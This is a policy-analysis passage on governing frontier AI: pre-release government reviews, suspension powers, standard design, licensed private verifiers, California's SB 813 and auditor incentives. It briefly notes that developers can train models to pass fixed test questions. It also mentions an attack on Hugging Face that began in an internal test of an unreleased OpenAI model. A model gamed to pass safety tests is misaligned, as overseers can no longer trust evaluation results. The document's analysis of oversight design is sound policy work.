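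The leaked draft required very little of developers and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A company could choose to give the government access to a new model for 90 days before its release, so that officials and selected partners could find and fix the software weaknesses it might expose. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to set the threshold for the most capable models.

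Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that even a voluntary review has drawbacks. A developer that takes part may release its model later than a rival that refuses. Officials can also favour some companies when they choose the partners who receive early access. But they thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks and warned that, without a settled procedure, the government would improvise in an emergency.

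Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order kept the review voluntary and again ruled out licensing. Developers could now give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. This period is not directly comparable to the earlier 90 days, which ended with the model's release, but the government's own period of early access probably became much shorter. The industry's objections may have caused the change, although no public record of the editing confirms this.

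The government still improvised after the order was signed. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic only ten days later, when agencies had barely had time to set up the review. Even a completed review would not have given agencies the power to suspend a model.

### Reviews that run out of time

Under the June order, government testers might discover that a model can help someone make a virus, but they could not stop the model's release. Their warning could still prompt the developer to strengthen its safeguards and help hospitals or software companies prepare. If the developer ignored the warning and people died, their families could use the warning as evidence that the harm was foreseeable. But a developer that expects bad results can decline the review.

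On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would create a mandatory review. The NSA would have 30 days to test a model for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and could get another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, developers could release the model anyway.

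| Question | Order of 2 June | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | No | Yes |
| How long can the government test the model? | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 |
| Can a bad result delay release? | No | Generally yes, until the developer follows the recommendations |
| What if the government is late? | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model |

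The deadline in the bill protects developers from officials who never finish. But as in the bargaining model, the default outcome strengthens the side that prefers it. A developer that expects difficult recommendations gains if the government runs out of time, so it has a reason to supply documents slowly.

Unintentional delays could have the same effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a three-month period in which developers released six models. If developers submitted one model every 15 days and a single government team needed 30 days to test each, the team would finish only the first three in time, even with the full extension for every review. The other three, possibly including the most dangerous one, could go on sale without a completed review.

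More staff would be the obvious remedy. Gottheimer said that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, so Congress would have to pay for more reviewers. Congress could also pause the review deadline while a developer owes the government information, as American merger law does. Companies planning a large merger can normally go ahead after 30 days if the government does nothing, but if it asks for more information, they must wait until 30 days after supplying it.

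Forbidding release until the reviewer approves would solve the problem of missed deadlines, but an understaffed office could then hold back safe models for months, and a hostile official could block a company by leaving its file unread. A short extension that requires public reasons would limit both dangers better than an open-ended wait.

### False alarms and late stops

Any rule for stopping models will sometimes halt a safe one or act too late against a dangerous one. If officials need less proof to act, they will stop more dangerous models in time but also halt more safe ones.

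A model can be worth suspending even if it probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Suppose a mistaken 45-day suspension costs a developer and its customers $2 billion, while a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If evaluators raised alarms about 50 models and were right about only one, suspending all 50 would waste $98 billion and prevent $100 billion in harm. A 2% chance of catastrophe would therefore be enough to justify suspending a model. A judge who required the catastrophe to be more likely than not would refuse to suspend any of the 50.

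The calculation assumes that the evaluators are honest and that a suspension always works. It also leaves out the damage 49 false alarms would do to public trust, and a hostile official could easily hide an abusive order among them. But it explains why the FRONTIER Act requires less evidence at first and more after 45 days, when the government has had time to test the model.

If a judge could lift a mistaken order after five days, the mistake would cost about $220 million instead of $2 billion, and a suspension would be worthwhile at a risk of only about 0.2%. Quick court review would therefore protect developers and make it reasonable for officials to act on weaker evidence.

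The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. After an assessment, the bill gives a very large developer 14 days to describe how it will respond to its evaluator's recommendations, and the evaluator then has a week to judge whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary can order another assessment at any time. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

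Under Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the government could intervene even later. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order them to slow or shut down the system. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

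Even a quick suspension may come too late once a developer has published a model's weights, because an order against the developer won't delete the copies that people have already downloaded and can keep running. The government would have to find the danger before release, and a review may miss it if the review is voluntary or runs out of time.

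## Strict rules or room to innovate: judging a change to a standard

Loosening a standard can correct a flaw in it or remove a protection. Suppose a rule requires developers to give every new model a particular virology quiz, and by 2027 every model gets nearly all the answers right. The quiz no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, so dropping it saves money without making the public less safe. But if legislators also drop the duty to test for biological risks, the public loses a protection.

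Most real changes are harder to classify, because nobody has measured what the rule costs or how much harm it prevents. Both sides then rely on general arguments about strict rules, and evidence from other industries can test some of those arguments.

### The case for leaving developers room

Tests for dangerous capabilities are new, and a law that requires a particular test too early may force developers to keep using a poor one. Carvão and colleagues add that companies may respond to badly designed rules by moving work to less regulated countries, or by redesigning products in ways that hide the risk without removing it.

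Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. Dean Ball gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Legislators set thresholds that defined frontier models by features such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning could greatly improve a model, and many of the thresholds would not have covered the resulting models.

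Costs fall hardest on small firms. An outside evaluation costing $5 million would take half the budget of a start-up with $10 million but add only 0.05% to the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion.

Finally, a central regulator may do its job badly. Companies can capture it, and a government can turn the regulator against a firm it dislikes, as some feared when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The regulator may also be underfunded. Ball points out that Congress has not properly funded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, although both parties support the controls.

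### The case for strictness

Competition can push companies to take more risk than they would choose together. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two companies racing for one large prize. A company that skips safety work moves faster but may cause a disaster and lose the prize as a result.

If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, two careful companies earn more in total than two reckless ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 33%. But a careful company loses to a reckless rival, so competition keeps both reckless until the chance reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, a rule that binds both companies makes both better off. (For a speed advantage of *s*, these limits are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).) The basic model ignores harm to outsiders, and counting it would strengthen the case for a rule.

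Nobody knows the real probabilities, but companies have behaved roughly as the model predicts. By July 2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and Anthropic gave its competitors' progress as a reason.

Some harm is also irreversible. Legislators can repeal a rule that proves too strict, but nobody can recall published model weights or undo an epidemic. This argument for strict rules is strongest for a few extreme dangers. For ordinary ones, a strict rule can also do irreversible harm, since people may die while it delays a useful medical system.

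Vague duties are hard to enforce, which is why the electricity regulator FERC objected to the phrase "reasonable cost" in the cold-weather standard. A legislature can let developers choose their methods and still state clearly what they must achieve.

### What studies of other rules found

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. It estimated that the law cut weekly deals in the EU by about 18% and the size of the average deal by about 40%. The paper covered only the first few months after the law took effect, when investors were least sure what it required.

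Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. They mostly dropped small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17% and the shares of Google and Facebook grew. Overall, these effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers.

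*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found a larger effect. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, and the study did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained.

These results support the worry about small firms, but they are weak evidence against frontier safety laws. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, while most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers.

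Exempting small companies can also discourage innovation. French labour law places extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) that firms just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by more than 5%. Adding duties gradually, as the FRONTIER Act does with its three tiers, makes each increase smaller.

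Cost estimates for the AI Act varied widely because they rested on different assumptions. In 2021, the Commission estimated that the supplier of a high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. That July, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and that a small business with one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000.

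Researchers at CEPS, which had helped prepare the study behind the Commission's figures, disputed this. They said the €31 billion estimate put compliance at 17% of a system's cost, a figure that applied only to high-risk systems whose makers didn't already meet any of the requirements. Most of the €400,000 was the one-time cost of setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have. All these estimates predate the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so they don't measure what those duties cost.

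Strict rules can also encourage invention. The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods, which sometimes save enough to cover the cost of complying. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre tested part of this idea in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016) by comparing companies in the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. The market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it covered, and they did not patent less in other fields. But it covered so few companies that Europe's low-carbon patents rose by only about 1%.

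The carbon market limits total emissions and lets companies decide how to cut them. Its success supports setting a firm limit and letting companies choose how to meet it. The GDPR studies support lighter duties for small firms. Neither finding justifies requiring less of the largest AI developers.

### Three kinds of rule for one danger

A legislature that wants to stop models from helping someone make a biological weapon can write three kinds of rule.

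| Kind of rule | What it might require | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Ask the model 500 set questions and withhold it if it answers more than 5% | Anyone can check the result | Developers can train the model to pass, and the questions age |
| Outcome-based | Show that the model gives an untrained person no significant help | Developers can use the best available method | Someone must judge whether the evidence is good enough |
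| Process-based | Assess the risk, write a plan and follow it | The plan can change as knowledge improves | Developers can write an easy plan |

China's standard for generative AI is an example of a prescriptive standard. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. A 95% refusal rate may be adequate for offensive remarks, but it would be far too low for questions about weapons. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer.

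Outcome-based rules have a different problem with rare disasters. A government can count road accidents to see whether self-driving cars are safe enough, but it can't wait for an epidemic to judge whether an AI system is. Even if careless oversight led to a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The government therefore has to judge safety from tests, which requires much of the expertise that an outcome-based rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

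SB 53 is mostly process-based. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would add a check on the largest developers' plans.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose giving verifiers a much larger role. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry committees lack the democratic authority to settle questions such as what counts as discrimination. Under their proposal, the government would decide what result it wanted, and competing private regulators would work out how to achieve it.

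For biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then license companies whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model could not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant and raise their expectations as attacks and tests improved. A company whose work fell short could lose its licence.

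Licensed verification companies would compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency, because each would have to achieve the result the government set. They would also have a commercial reason to invent better tests. Each country could license the companies it trusted, so a developer might be able to use one company to satisfy several governments, even if their laws differed.

The proposal is harder to apply to frontier AI than to a large industry. Hadfield and Clark expect governments to find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than a thousand companies. But there are only a few frontier developers, so supervising the private regulators might be as much work as supervising the developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. A private regulator with four clients that pay equal fees would lose a quarter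 of its income if one left after a bad report.

### Paying verifiers to be careful

Bova and colleagues modelled how a government could pay private regulators to do good work. In their model, a careful regulator catches 60% of unsafe companies but spends more than a careless one, which catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they are dealing with before deciding how safe to be.

The government could pay verifiers a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it could pay them regularly and take the money back if they miss an unsafe company. The table shows a verifier's profit if companies behave safely only when their verifier is careful. Careful work costs 1 unit more than careless work, and the payment is 1.2 units.

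| Payment scheme | Careful verifier | Careless verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Regular payment, withdrawn after a miss | +0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because the verifier is paid only for catching violations. A careful verifier deters companies from taking risks, so it has no violations to catch and loses money. It then stops being careful, and the companies go back to taking risks. Regular payments reward the verifier for deterring violations.

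However, the second scheme fails to keep verifiers careful if companies take risks no matter who is watching. A careful verifier then keeps its payment only when it catches both competitors, which happens 36% of the time, so it loses about 0.57 units on average and does better by being careless. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, since verifiers stop spending money where they can't change behaviour and so slow down fewer harmless projects. For a danger such as biological weapons, it is a serious flaw, and the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units to correct it.

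In the same model, a government regulator with equally good tests deters all the recklessness that society wants to prevent, but also punishes companies for risks worth taking. This is the paper's main argument for a market. The paper also finds that excessive regulation matters much less when AI could do great harm to outsiders, so the argument is weakest for catastrophic risks. The simulations used 50 verifiers and 50 AI companies, far more than there are at the frontier.

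Regular payments also work only if the government can find out what a verifier missed. The government would still need its own testers, so licensing private verifiers is a poor reason to cut the budget of a public body such as the EU's AI Office.

### Protection from lawsuits, and California's SB 813

Ball would make verification voluntary and reward developers for choosing it. A certified developer could not be sued under injury law when someone else misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The verifier would audit the developer every year.

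The government could revoke a careless verifier's licence, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. That threat would give developers a reason not to choose the most lenient verifier. But officials might hesitate to use such a broad penalty, particularly if one verifier covered most of the industry. Ball calls it a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct.

California considered a similar exchange in Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow. The table combines the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

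| Version | Who approves verifiers? | How does their approval help a developer in court? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | The developer is immune |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | The court presumes reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | The presumption is gone |
| Signed September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

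Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to empty someone's bank account, and the victim sues the developer. Under the first version, the certificate would probably have ended the case. Under the second, the victim would have had to prove that the developer was careless despite its certificate. Under the final law, the jury can consider the audit along with the other evidence, including any warning the developer ignored.

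Victims are better off with the final version, but developers have less reason to hire a verifier, because the law doesn't require an audit and offers developers little for getting one. Some may still hire one to reassure customers or to have evidence ready for a lawsuit. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria, and a verifier's first yearly report is due no sooner than 12 months after the agency approves the verifier.

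The agency must consider whether a verifier has enough technical expertise and is free of the developer's control. Developers may pay verifiers at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. It has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will help write the criteria for the verifiers that check it.

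A companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, also became law in September. Its 2025 version would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from Sen. McNerney's office, says the two sponsors amended their bills to work together. At one stage, SB 813 depended on AB 1405 becoming law.

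### Can a verifier be strict with a company that pays it?

California's ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from promising a verifier a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. Verifiers that want repeat business may therefore compete to be lenient, as Charlie Bullock warned about Anthropic's draft bill.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 of them, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some measurements repeated. In the second year, the researchers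 also paid these auditors for accuracy.

Auditors paired with factories in the usual way often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Repeating a complex test on an AI model that changes often is also harder than measuring smoke twice. But the results show that how auditors are selected and paid can greatly affect their reports, even when they have the same training and the law stays the same.

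Congress could adapt this system to the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers choose and pay their verifiers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the new Under Secretary could assign each one a verifier from the licensed list and repeat some of the tests. The drawback is that verifiers would compete less on price and methods, and Hadfield and Clark consider this competition the main benefit of a market. They want developers to be able to switch verifiers easily, but that also makes it easier to punish a strict one. A compromise would be to let developers switch only after a fixed term, or to require them to publish their reason for switching and the last verifier's findings.

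Licences don't help if the government fails to supervise the people who hold them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had legal protection from liability for their mistakes and no formal public supervision. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, whose crashes followed repeated official warnings that oversight of the company was inadequate. Both cases are reasons for caution about Ball's exchange, because protecting developers from lawsuits removes one check and leaves the public more dependent on government supervision of verifiers.

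### A test for any proposed change

The earlier five-question comparison shows what a change does to a standard. To judge whether the change is justified, a reader can ask what evidence supports it, who asked for it, whether another protection replaces the one removed, and whether the change expires or will be reviewed. The table applies these questions to two changes from earlier sections.

| Question | New York stops requiring reports of theft alone | The EU delays its rules for listed high-risk uses |
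|---|---|---|
| What evidence supports it? | No published evidence that reporting thefts is too costly | Well-documented delays in the technical standards |
| Who asked for it? | The governor, after a trade group sought a law closer to California's | The Commission, with support from industry |
| Does another protection replace it? | No | No, not during the delay |
| Does it expire or face a review? | No expiry date | The delay ends in December 2027, but some older systems stay exempt |

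New York's change does badly on every question. The EU's delay is easier to defend because it had a real practical reason and a fixed end. But the permanent exemption for older systems needs its own justification, because late standards explain only why companies needed more time to comply.

Evidence should address the specific change proposed. "The rule will cost $100 million" is a weak argument if most of the saving comes from exempting companies, as it did in California's rules on automated decisions. It is better to compare the cost of the provision with the harm it prevents, and to explain why a cheaper form or a later date would not be enough. Where companies hold the data, legislators can grant a concession on the condition that the companies publish it.

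Companies are often the first to notice that a test doesn't work, so a proposed change can't be judged only by who asks for it. Who asks can still be a reason to look for confirmation from someone who gains nothing from the change. For example, Fathom's role in SB 813 did not make the early versions wrong, but an immunity that would mainly benefit developers needed support from people outside the industry.

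A rule that replaces another must cover the same danger. One amendment to SB 1047 let developers record their safety tests later, and it met this condition because developers still had to run the tests. Requiring developers to publish a policy instead of running the tests would not have met it, because a developer could publish an honest policy and still release a dangerous model.

When the evidence is uncertain, an expiry date lets legislators try a looser rule without making it permanent. They could suspend a disputed test for 18 months, require developers to report what they use instead, and have the test return automatically unless someone shows that it was useless. A review that can only loosen the rule, such as the FRONTIER Act's review, which can only raise thresholds, doesn't offer the same safeguard.

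People who want stricter rules should answer the same questions. A new test needs evidence that it detects something dangerous, and its supporters may include companies that sell it. If the test proves useless, a review date gives legislators a chance to remove it before developers spend years on it.
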